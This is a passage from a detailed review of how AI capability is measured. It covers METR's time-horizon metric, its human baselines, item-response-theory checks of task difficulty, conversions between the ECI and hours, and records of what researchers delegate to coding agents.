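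METR acknowledges that its human times are probably longer than professionals would take to do equivalent work in their own jobs. A reader who imagines two hours of an experienced employee's work would therefore overestimate what a two-hour horizon means. This difference in times is likely smaller for the main suite, whose tasks need little background, than for changes to an unfamiliar program.

METR defends using contractors' times on the grounds that the AI systems also lack the maintainers' background. On the internal changes, the systems did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. This supports using contractors to predict AI success, though the evidence comes from few tasks. Each horizon should also come with a description of the people whose times it is based on, since top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors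 even without extra background.

SWE-bench Verified shows how the choice of people can distort a trend. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were shorter than contractors' times, especially for the easiest tasks. This gap lowers the horizons of weaker systems more than those of stronger ones, which may help explain why horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days.

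### Failed attempts and guessed times

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose one of three people finishes a task in two hours, and the other two give up after five. METR would record two hours, although two of the three would have needed more than five hours, if they could have finished at all.

Statisticians handle such data with survival analysis, which treats a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes that person longer than five hours. Kwa agrees that this would lengthen the measured times, but explains that METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If someone stopped because of a technical problem, for example, counting the attempt would make the task look longer than it is. The correct times are probably between those the two methods produce.

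Ignoring failures makes horizons too short, while timing contractors who are unfamiliar with the work, instead of maintainers, makes them too long by the standard of experienced staff. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

The main problem with the longest tasks is that few people have been timed on them. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The other 26 have estimated times. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This problem is more serious for the best systems of 2026, because their horizons depend mostly on long tasks.

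Kwa concedes that the SWAA tasks, at the short end of the scale, are of lower quality than some existing easy benchmarks. But Kwa argues that precision matters little there, because the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

### An outside reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tested how much these errors matter. METR calculates its intervals as if each human time were exactly known, but the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and doubling times.

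| What the reanalysis tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the human times | Intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Effect of any variation on the doubling time | Less than 10% |

The factor of 2.3 is the most important result for anyone who quotes a single horizon. A reported horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 hours if all the people timed were unusually slow, or about 23 hours if they were all unusually fast. Random errors matter far less because they partly average out across tasks.

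The stable doubling time agrees with METR's sensitivity tests, in which random errors in the human times hardly changed the trend. But ErnestScribbler describes one possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the measured human times would be too short for long tasks relative to short ones. Recent systems' horizons would then be too low relative to those of older systems, and true progress would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

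### Disputes about the baselines

Some critics think that the 80% horizons are much too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that they are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the post argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length.

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can lower a system's average success rate. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing a typical 30-minute task, but half of all 30-minute tasks are three units harder than typical on the logistic scale and half are three units easier. Its chances are 17% on the hard half and 99% on the easy half, for an average of 58%. The average falls below 80% because the harder tasks reduce its chances by 63 percentage points, while the easier ones raise them by only 19.

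METR's curve should already reflect part of this variation, because it pools all tasks of a given length and becomes flatter when their results are mixed. The remaining error depends on how well a logistic curve fits the pooled results at high success rates, where Kwa also considers the fit weak. According to the post, the correction changes forecast dates by at most about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing its slope. The post also says its intervals are too narrow, because its author lacked the raw human times and had to treat them as exact.

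*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to METR's use of a fixed 50% success rate. People also fail more often at long tasks, so the fixed rate becomes a stricter test for AI, relative to people, as tasks get longer. The post therefore argues that METR's trend underestimates how fast AI is approaching human performance, and proposes measuring the horizon relative to people's success rate.

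METR's baselines offer some support, since people succeeded in 95% of attempts at the short tasks and only 51% at the longer ones. However, the second figure includes failures that had little to do with difficulty, so it understates what people can do. The post acknowledges that the estimates are quite sensitive to the human baselines and that METR needs better ones. Using a stronger baseline moved the predicted date for AI to match people on these software tasks from early 2026 to late 2026.

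Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a more general criticism, treating the chart's popularity as a sign of how easily flawed research can win over experts. Defenders answered that METR had found similar trends in other domains, using other benchmarks. The critic replied, also in Transformer, that many of the human times in those domains are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and that AI developers train heavily for all of these benchmarks. The similar trends could therefore share the same errors.

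That reply weakens the evidence from other domains as independent confirmation of the trend, but it does not show that the trend is wrong. The guessed times could produce a false exponential trend only if they were too long by a factor that grew with task length and became large. The critic's objection is stronger against exact horizons and recent accelerations, where a twofold error is enough to change the conclusion.

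Some readers discussing another critique, *how to game the metr plot*, argued that Claude Opus 4.5's interval is so wide that there is too little data for reliable conclusions. They also questioned the use of a logistic curve. One commenter replied that many other curves also fit the results and still give exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues are likewise more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one system's horizon.

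## Does human time match difficulty for AI?

In calculating time horizons, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Evaluators can test this by using item response theory (IRT) to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results alone, then comparing these estimates with the human times.

### A bend in the line

Nguyen and Fithian did this in October 2026 with METR's public data. They began with a version of METR's formula in which every system has the same slope:

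log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

METR's published fit gives each system its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian used a fit with one slope shared across systems as their baseline because it predicted results better on 11 of 12 accuracy measures.

They then built two statistical models that allow the line to bend. The first replaces log₂(human time) with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls and is the same for every system. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, which did not improve on the shared slope, probably because each curve had too little data.

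The second is an explanatory IRT model, in which every task has its own difficulty and human time explains part of it:

difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + family effect + task effect

Here f is again a shared spline. The family effect is what a group of related tasks has in common, and the task effect is what remains. The model gives less weight to repeated runs of a system on the same task, because their results are similar and so add little information. If runs were independent, a system would get the same result on every run for about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%.

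To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Keeping families together prevented a model from predicting a task after seeing a near-copy of it. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures.

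The improvement comes mainly from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do half of the three-minute tasks is close to doing half of the thirty-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability multiplies its horizon by ten. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

This mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era systems, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all three methods give nearly the same curve, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. It is unclear whether the flat stretch reflects software work in general or the particular tasks METR included.

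The bend raises a doubt about longer tasks. The tasks in this dataset take people up to about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty flattened again, horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement, and if it steepened, progress would seem to stall. An evaluator who fits only a straight line would miss either change.

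Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability from the second model without converting it to time. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched METR's chart better than the second model's own horizons did, because a system's ability depends on its results across all the tasks and a bend in one part of the range has little effect on it. METR's chart may therefore record ability on software tasks accurately even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

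### Anchoring in three steps

Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as one case of anchoring, which means expressing a unitless ability in an outside unit. The Lexile Framework had already done something similar for reading. Their general recipe has three steps:

1. Estimate task difficulties and system abilities from passes and failures.
2. Regress the difficulties on the outside measurement, such as human time, to find a curve that converts one into the other.
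3. Invert the curve. For each system, find the human time whose predicted difficulty gives it a 50% chance of success.

Suppose the first step gives the following difficulties for five invented tasks:

| Task | Human time | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find a setting in a file | 30 seconds | −2.4 |
| Rename the columns of a table | 2 minutes | −0.2 |
| Correct a failing test | 8 minutes | 0 |
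| Add a search box to a web page | 32 minutes | 0.2 |
| Find a memory leak | 128 minutes | 2.4 |

In the second step, the evaluator can fit a straight line, which for these tasks is difficulty = 0.5 × (log₂(minutes) − 3), or draw a curve through all five points. The third step then gives two possible horizons for each of three imaginary systems:

| System | Ability | Horizon from the line | Horizon from the curve | Chance on the 8-minute task |
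|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.2 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 45% |
| Q | 0.2 | 11 minutes | 32 minutes | 55% |
| R | 2.4 | 223 minutes | 128 minutes | 92% |

On the curve, Q's horizon is 16 times as long as P's, although Q is only slightly better at every task. R's horizon is only four times as long as Q's, although R is far more capable than Q. Someone who saw only the horizons would therefore mistake the smaller gain for the larger one. The straight line ranks the two gains correctly but gives the wrong horizons. It puts Q's horizon at 11 minutes, although Q has an even chance of completing a 32-minute task.

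### Predictiveness and comparability

Anchoring ability to an outside unit, such as human time, is only useful if that unit is closely related to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests of this. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number each is enough to describe difficulty and ability, and that the human times are sound. Other critics have questioned all three assumptions.

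The first test, predictiveness, is whether human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. The evaluator plots each task's difficulty against its human time and compares how steeply the curve rises with how widely the tasks scatter around it. For reference, Nguyen and Fithian draw the line at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well overall for METR's software tasks, but for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the curve is much flatter than the reference line.

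The second test, comparability, is whether the same multiple of human time means the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Systems P, Q and R fail it. To check real systems, the evaluator picks several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, and plots the chance of success at each length across successive AI releases. In METR's data, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so a move from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon goes with only a small improvement at every other length.

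If human time fails either test, the difficulties from the first step are still valid. Evaluators can report abilities in IRT units, but they can't convert them into hours.

### From AI results back to human time

If human time tracks difficulty for AI closely enough, evaluators can also estimate human time from AI results, without timing anyone. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

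They then applied this conversion to the other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of competition hacking challenges, their estimates were between half and double the first human solver's time for 92.3% of tasks, although the R² was only 0.45. Estimates that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from the task descriptions were too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the converted estimates increased with the benchmark's rough time bands.

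These results support a broad link between human time and AI difficulty in technical work, but they do not rule out the bend. Under the BRIDGE conversion, a 30-minute task should be about 3.3 units harder than a 2-minute task, but Nguyen and Fithian found almost no difference. Both results can come from similar data because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a straight line can explain most of the variation over that range while still being wrong in the middle.

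The Cybench test also leaves out every challenge that no AI system solved, because IRT cannot reliably estimate their difficulty. These challenges are probably among the hardest for people too, so the errors may be larger for the tasks that matter most in tracking the best systems.

The estimates for GDPval are harder to believe. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed its tasks to reflect real work, yet BRIDGE most often estimated that they take people 4 to 15 minutes. AI systems may find these tasks easy for their length, or the AI judge that marked the work may have been lenient. In either case, BRIDGE's estimate would be short, because the method assumes that tasks on which AI scores well are quick for people. Likewise, it would give an estimate of hours for a two-minute task that most systems fail. BRIDGE therefore cannot show that this assumption holds in a field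 where nobody has been timed.

Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months, which they present as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent because their hours come from METR's timings. BRIDGE also puts the horizon of the best system of late 2025 at roughly two hours, while METR measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

Another shortcut is to ask a language model how long a task would take a person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tested such estimates on 1,000 competition programming problems. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is strong enough to separate simple problems from complicated ones, but too weak to show a bend like the one in METR's data.

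*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the creator of the WeirdML benchmark, used four language models to estimate how long 17 machine-learning tasks would take a human. The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. On the three tasks that the creator also estimated, the models' times were three to eight times longer than the creator's.

The WeirdML analysis also tested whether a given human time corresponds to the same difficulty for AI at different standards of success. Each task had several pass marks, from 25% to 95%, with a separate estimate of human time for each. GPT-5's horizon was shorter at the high marks, though it should have been about the same at every mark if human time captured difficulty for AI. The creator suggests that some tasks take people a long time because they require a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily, while others take just as long because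 they require an insight. Errors in the estimated times could also explain part of the difference.

### Office work, video and computer screens

The link between human time and difficulty for AI is much weaker outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 kinds of work task from the US government's occupational database, all at least partly text-based. They gave 41 language models realistic examples of these tasks. Workers with experience of the job estimated how long each example would take a person and rated whether a manager would accept the AI's answer without edits.

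Mertens and colleagues found that AI success fell only slightly as human time rose. On their fitted curve, AI succeeded on about 68% of tasks that take people ten minutes and 55% of tasks that take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A tenfold increase in human time cut the odds of success by about a quarter. When they applied the same analysis to METR's data, a tenfold increase cut the odds by about two thirds.

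They think the most likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much office work does not. They also considered other explanations. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which nearly every system passes, but leaving out the shortest ones hardly changed METR's slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Fitting each language model separately did not produce steep curves either.

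The occupation seems to matter less. Computer and mathematical jobs had nearly the same slope as the whole sample. In 11 of the 22 job families, including law and healthcare, human time had no detectable effect on success. The format may partly explain this. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the AI had to answer in at most 700 words, so even a task that takes a person several days required only one short text. Raters may also overlook what a short answer to a long task leaves out.

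A flat curve makes the horizon a misleading measure of progress. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues found, a system with a 50% success rate doubles its horizon by improving only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 on METR's steeper curve. In the Mertens data, horizons doubled every 2.7 months while success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates. A steady exponential trend in horizons is also not evidence that human time matches difficulty for AI, because their data show such a trend even though human time predicts little about success.

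METR's 2025 study of other domains, by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, reports similar exponential trends, but METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time had a low correlation with AI success on the study's questions about videos, where Kwa and Cheng doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure. A question about a long video may be easy because the answer is on screen throughout, and one about a short clip may depend on a detail that the AI fails to see.

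The evidence from computer use is more mixed. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the XLANG Lab and its collaborators tested AI systems on 108 workflows, such as claiming expenses across email, a banking site and an old company portal. The typical workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The table compares human time with the mean partial score of five AI systems on each task. A task counts as hard for AI if that score was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.7.

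| Human time | Share of tasks hard for AI |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Tasks that take people longer were also harder for AI, as expected under a time-horizon measure. But only 11.1% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes were easy for AI. People can close a moving pop-up or see that an edited video looks wrong without much thought, but an AI system that works from occasional screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be.

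The result for short tasks probably comes from very few cases. The published percentages fit a split of 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long tasks, which would mean one short task was easy for AI and four were hard. The designers also selected workflows for their complexity, so the short ones may be unusually difficult. The evidence is better for the longest tasks, since no system fully completed any workflow longer than 163 minutes.

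These studies suggest that human time predicts AI success well when tasks resemble METR's, with definite answers and many dependent steps. It is a weaker predictor when perception is the main obstacle, or when a short piece of text is enough to pass.

### Does any scale have equal steps?

Even if human time perfectly matched difficulty for AI, it would not show how much AI has improved. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so none can show whether one advance was larger than another.

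Lewis separates two links, one from a test score to the trait the test measures, and another from that trait to the capability people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking, but both would have to be almost exact to compare the sizes of two improvements. For example, a faster runner is probably a better footballer, other things being equal, but running twice as fast does not make someone twice as good at football. Similarly, getting twice as good at answering software questions does not mean getting twice as good at software.

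The spacing between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the logistic curve, as Lord's objection would suggest. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-off ends, which fitted their benchmark data about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The choice of curve would not change the broad trend much, but it could change which of two neighbouring releases appears to be the larger improvement.

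Lewis is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the systems they measure. Designers build new benchmarks to separate the best current systems, and benchmarks released since 2024 separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. This could make steady progress look faster from 2024 onwards. Lewis suspects a similar effect in METR's suite, where the very short SWAA tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. If so, the same flaw could have produced the speed-up in both charts, and their agreement would be weak evidence that progress accelerated. Lewis describes the evidence for this flaw as far from conclusive, because sharper benchmarks are also compatible with a real acceleration.

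Because a single logistic curve has to fit both kinds of METR task, better results can also lower a model's 50% horizon. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about 25%. The perfect results on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis also asks why improvement should be measured in hours rather than in the logarithm of hours. On METR's suite, each additional 6 percentage points of score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so the same results look like exponential progress in hours but steady progress in the logarithm. Human times are also a doubtful guide to how much people differ in capability. METR's maintainers change their own software faster than its contractors do, but few people would say they are ten times as capable.

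Treating hours as a literal measure of capability leads to odd conclusions about AI as well. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The difference is 426 minutes, so this one update would count as a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

One reader replied that temperature scales once had the same problem. Different thermometers disagree between their fixed points, but physicists still found a scale that works. Lewis hopes that AI research might eventually do the same, but notes that thermometer fluids expand in nearly the same way, while measures of AI follow curves of quite different shapes. Another reader argued that ECI and time horizons express the same quantity in different units, so that linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Lewis would largely agree, but it would remain unclear which unit,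 if either, has equal steps.

Lewis accepts that the Rasch model gives equal intervals when all of a test's items discriminate equally. But those intervals are equal in the odds of passing items, which may still be a distorted measure of capability.

Lewis's argument is strong against claims such as "AI is now twice as capable" but weaker against many practical uses of time horizons. A company that wants to know when AI will complete a week-long software project needs to know which tasks systems pass and how that is changing, but it does not need every hour on the scale to represent the same amount of capability. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by reporting the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, as Nguyen and Fithian do in their second plot. Lewis similarly recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones, and considers economic measures such as revenue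 the least bad summary.

### Converting the ECI into hours

ECI scores correlate strongly with the logarithm of METR's horizons, so an evaluator can fit a line to the systems that have both and use it to estimate horizons for systems that METR has not tested. This avoids timing people, which is slow.

The scores given earlier allow a rough estimate of how the time horizon grows with ECI. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January 2026 suite, while o3 has an ECI of 147.1 and a horizon of 121 minutes. Between these two systems, the horizon doubles every 3.5 ECI points. Between GPT-4, with an ECI of 126.2 and a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5, it doubles every 4.0 points, although the two GPT-4 figures come from different versions of the model.

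For Claude Opus 5, with an ECI of 161.6, the two lines predict horizons of about 35 and 26 hours. Across the 90% interval of the ECI score alone, the lower estimate would range from 16 to 44 hours. Revisions to the index add more uncertainty. The score for o3 changed by 2.8 points between versions, and a change of that size would alter a predicted horizon by a factor of about 1.6.

The conversion also assumes that every system lies near the same line. A system that is strong at coding but weak at vision could have a longer software horizon than its ECI suggests, because the index includes both. Liu and colleagues convert task by task instead, which shows where the estimate comes from. But neither method can be more accurate than the human times used to calibrate it, and most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times. A converted horizon is a useful forecast that METR can later check,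 but it doesn't replace the measurement.

### What would settle the question

Existing studies differ in their tasks, their grading and how they obtained human times, so nobody can tell which of these produces the steep slope in METR's data and the flat one in office work. Evaluators could test the effect of grading by swapping the methods, asking experienced workers whether a manager would accept the results of METR's tasks and writing strict automatic checks for some of the office tasks. If the slopes moved closer together, grading would explain much of the difference. Otherwise, the work itself would be the more likely cause.

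A larger study would choose tasks in several fields before any AI system had attempted them, time people on all of them, and estimate difficulty for AI separately with IRT. It would need many short tasks that depend on vision or timing, and many that take people more than 30 hours. If difficulty rose steadily with human time, and by similar amounts in every field, evaluators could justify a single scale in hours. If it rose steadily but by different amounts in different fields, each field would need its own time horizon. In fields where it hardly rose, evaluators would do better to report IRT abilities or success rates.

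The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes would be easier to investigate. Another team could write new software tasks of that length, time people on them, and run the older systems whose horizons fell in that range. If difficulty barely rose across the new tasks too, the flat stretch would be a feature of software work that future horizon charts should correct for. If difficulty rose steadily, METR's choice of tasks would be the more likely explanation.

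## Which scale predicts success on new kinds of work?

Evaluators test AI systems on some tasks to predict how they will do on others, and some of these predictions are much harder to make. Suppose a system has translated fifty contracts. Translating another contract would be a new task of the same kind. Planning a delivery route would be a new kind of task, though a benchmark could still supply exact instructions and a scorer. Being useful in a law firm would require real work, where clients change their minds and nobody has written an answer key.

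Benchmarks can provide evidence on new tasks and new kinds of task, because an evaluator can hide some results and try to predict them. For real work, the best evidence comes from METR's studies of messier tasks and from AI companies' records of what their researchers delegate to AI.

### Predicting from rated demands

A benchmark average predicts success poorly, even on tasks of the same kind. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of American competition mathematics problems. Someone who knew only that average would have to give the model the same 80% chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

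Comparing a question's demand levels with a system's abilities gives a prediction for each question. Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from an "assessor", a statistical model that learns from one AI system's past results how the demand levels and the chance of guessing correctly affect its success. They compared the assessor with two kinds of predictor that do not use the demand levels. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and the other is a language model trained further to predict success.

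The assessor gave better estimates than either, and its advantage was clearest on tasks and benchmarks it had not learned from. This is probably because a level 4 demand for logical reasoning means roughly the same thing in a law exam as in a puzzle. A predictor based on wording can learn that a system does well on questions that look a certain way, but that helps little when the questions look different.

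This is the strongest evidence that any of the scales can predict success on new kinds of task, but the new benchmarks still consisted of written questions with short answers. The comparison also does not show that ratings predict better than human time. One of the 18 scales, volume, reflects how long a competent person needs, so the assessor also uses a form of human time. Zhou and colleagues expect volume, atypicality and guessing to account for an important part of the assessor's success.

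### Predicting from other systems' results

When no system has attempted a task, item response theory (IRT) needs a difficulty estimate from another source, such as the task's wording or the time a human takes to complete it.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the version that uses human time when they hid whole families of METR's tasks from their IRT model. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for giving the probabilities they believe. One such rule is squared error, where lower scores are better. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

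The model's advantage over METR's straight line is evidence about new kinds of software task. It supports using human time as much as it supports using IRT, because human time was the only information the model had about each hidden task. Nobody appears to have tested the demand-based assessor and an IRT-based predictor on the same hidden tasks.

Other checks test new systems on old tasks. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question in six science, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, using the Rasch model and results from at least 4,354 language models for each benchmark. They then tested the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used in the estimates, and found that its accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

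Accuracy does not always fall as estimated difficulty rises. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) describes a similar test of six leading language models. Most did steadily worse on harder problems, but Claude 3 Opus did well on relatively hard chess puzzles, possibly because its training data contained more chess. A difficulty estimate based on other systems can therefore mislead an evaluator about a system with unusual training.

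Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with common, simpler measures. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a harder set. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. An evaluator who learned on MATH that long answers signal hard questions would therefore make worse predictions on MMLU-Pro than someone who ignored length.

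### Training at one difficulty, testing at another

Developers choosing training data also need to know whether a system that learns from easy tasks will improve at hard ones. Some earlier studies found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, while others found that the hardest data worked best. Kordi and colleagues suspected that this disagreement came partly from relying on people's judgements of difficulty, so they used their own IRT estimates instead.

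They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They then trained seven fairly small language models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was wide, training sometimes left a model worse than before. *Easy2Hard-Bench* also reports that training helps more when the training and test tasks are similar in difficulty, and that the benefits of training on harder tasks carry over less easily.

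These results concern how systems learn, but a difficulty scale has to predict what a system will do after training. If a system trained on easy questions fails the hard ones, the scale has predicted its results correctly, even though the system has generalised badly.

The results still matter to anyone who extends a trend from one generation of systems to the next. Suppose a developer trains a new system mainly on tasks that take people about an hour. Its success rate might rise a lot on those tasks but only a little on ten-hour tasks. An evaluator who tested only the one-hour tasks and assumed that a single ability governed both would overestimate the system's success on the longer ones.

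### Messier tasks and stricter graders

Tasks that a program can score are usually tidier than real work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make a task messy, such as irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change while the solver works, and no way for the solver to check the result. They gave each of their longer tasks one point for each of these properties it had.

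AI systems did worse on messier tasks than human time alone would predict, but their success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the suite. Messiness therefore seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth, at least over the narrow range that Kwa and colleagues could test. The average task scored about 3 points for messiness and none scored more than 8, whereas they thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

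METR tested the effect of the grader in a research update in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, and the model passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time. Its horizon was about an hour, which predicts a success rate somewhat below 50% on tasks of this length.

METR's staff then reviewed some of the work as a project's maintainers would and found that none of it was ready to use. Even the solutions that passed the tests had problems such as thin documentation, missing tests or untidy code, which the reviewers estimated would take an average of 26 minutes per solution to fix. The horizon had correctly predicted the automatic score, but not how much of the work would be ready to use.

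Both views of the result are reasonable. If the system lets an engineer finish a 1.3-hour job in 26 minutes, it has saved time, although it has not completed the job autonomously. The study covered only 18 tasks and one system from early 2025, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is today.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) includes tasks that no automatic program could score. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments.

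Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the systems scored arguments less well than people did. It also reports that newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas systems a year ago were clearly below it. Both statements about evaluation design can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being worth using, or if the evaluations that staff judged came mostly from older systems.

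Training may explain part of the gap between these tasks and software tasks. Developers have made AI better at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from the ones that score well. This works best when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

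If so, a scale calibrated on automatically scored tasks will overpredict success on work that needs judgement, whichever unit it uses. Human time in particular can understate the difficulty of such work, because an expert may make a good research decision in five minutes. A demand profile could in principle record what makes the decision hard, but Zhou and colleagues left out questions with several valid answers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

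### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of everyday use avoid some of the artificiality of benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks completed without human intervention:

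| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison, but the hours are still estimates of how long a person would take.

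Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not necessarily mean that agents became twice as good. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned. Such a change could have a large effect, because success differs widely between types of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

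If those were the only two types of task and the agents never improved, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 46% as monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 39%. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring. But it also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, and a shift towards harder work within each band of human time would hide some of the agents' improvement.

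Because the tasks were delegated, the figures are also weak evidence about research as a whole. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, and in the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Agents would probably succeed on less than 46% of a random sample of tasks that take a researcher two to four hours.

The rule against intervention can instead make agents look less capable than they are, because a researcher may step in when an agent is slow or has misunderstood a vague request, even if it would have succeeded eventually. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, agents would have succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks when researchers could help.

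That difference may explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern works under direction, so the announcement could be true even if the system succeeds much less often without help.

### Are real horizons dozens of times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that these records discredit the most popular charts of AI progress. He takes the task length, measured by how long a human needs, at which AI systems inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time, and compares it with the length that benchmarks and forecasts imply. Google's figure comes from the document that accompanied its Gemini 4 Argon model.

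| Prediction of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
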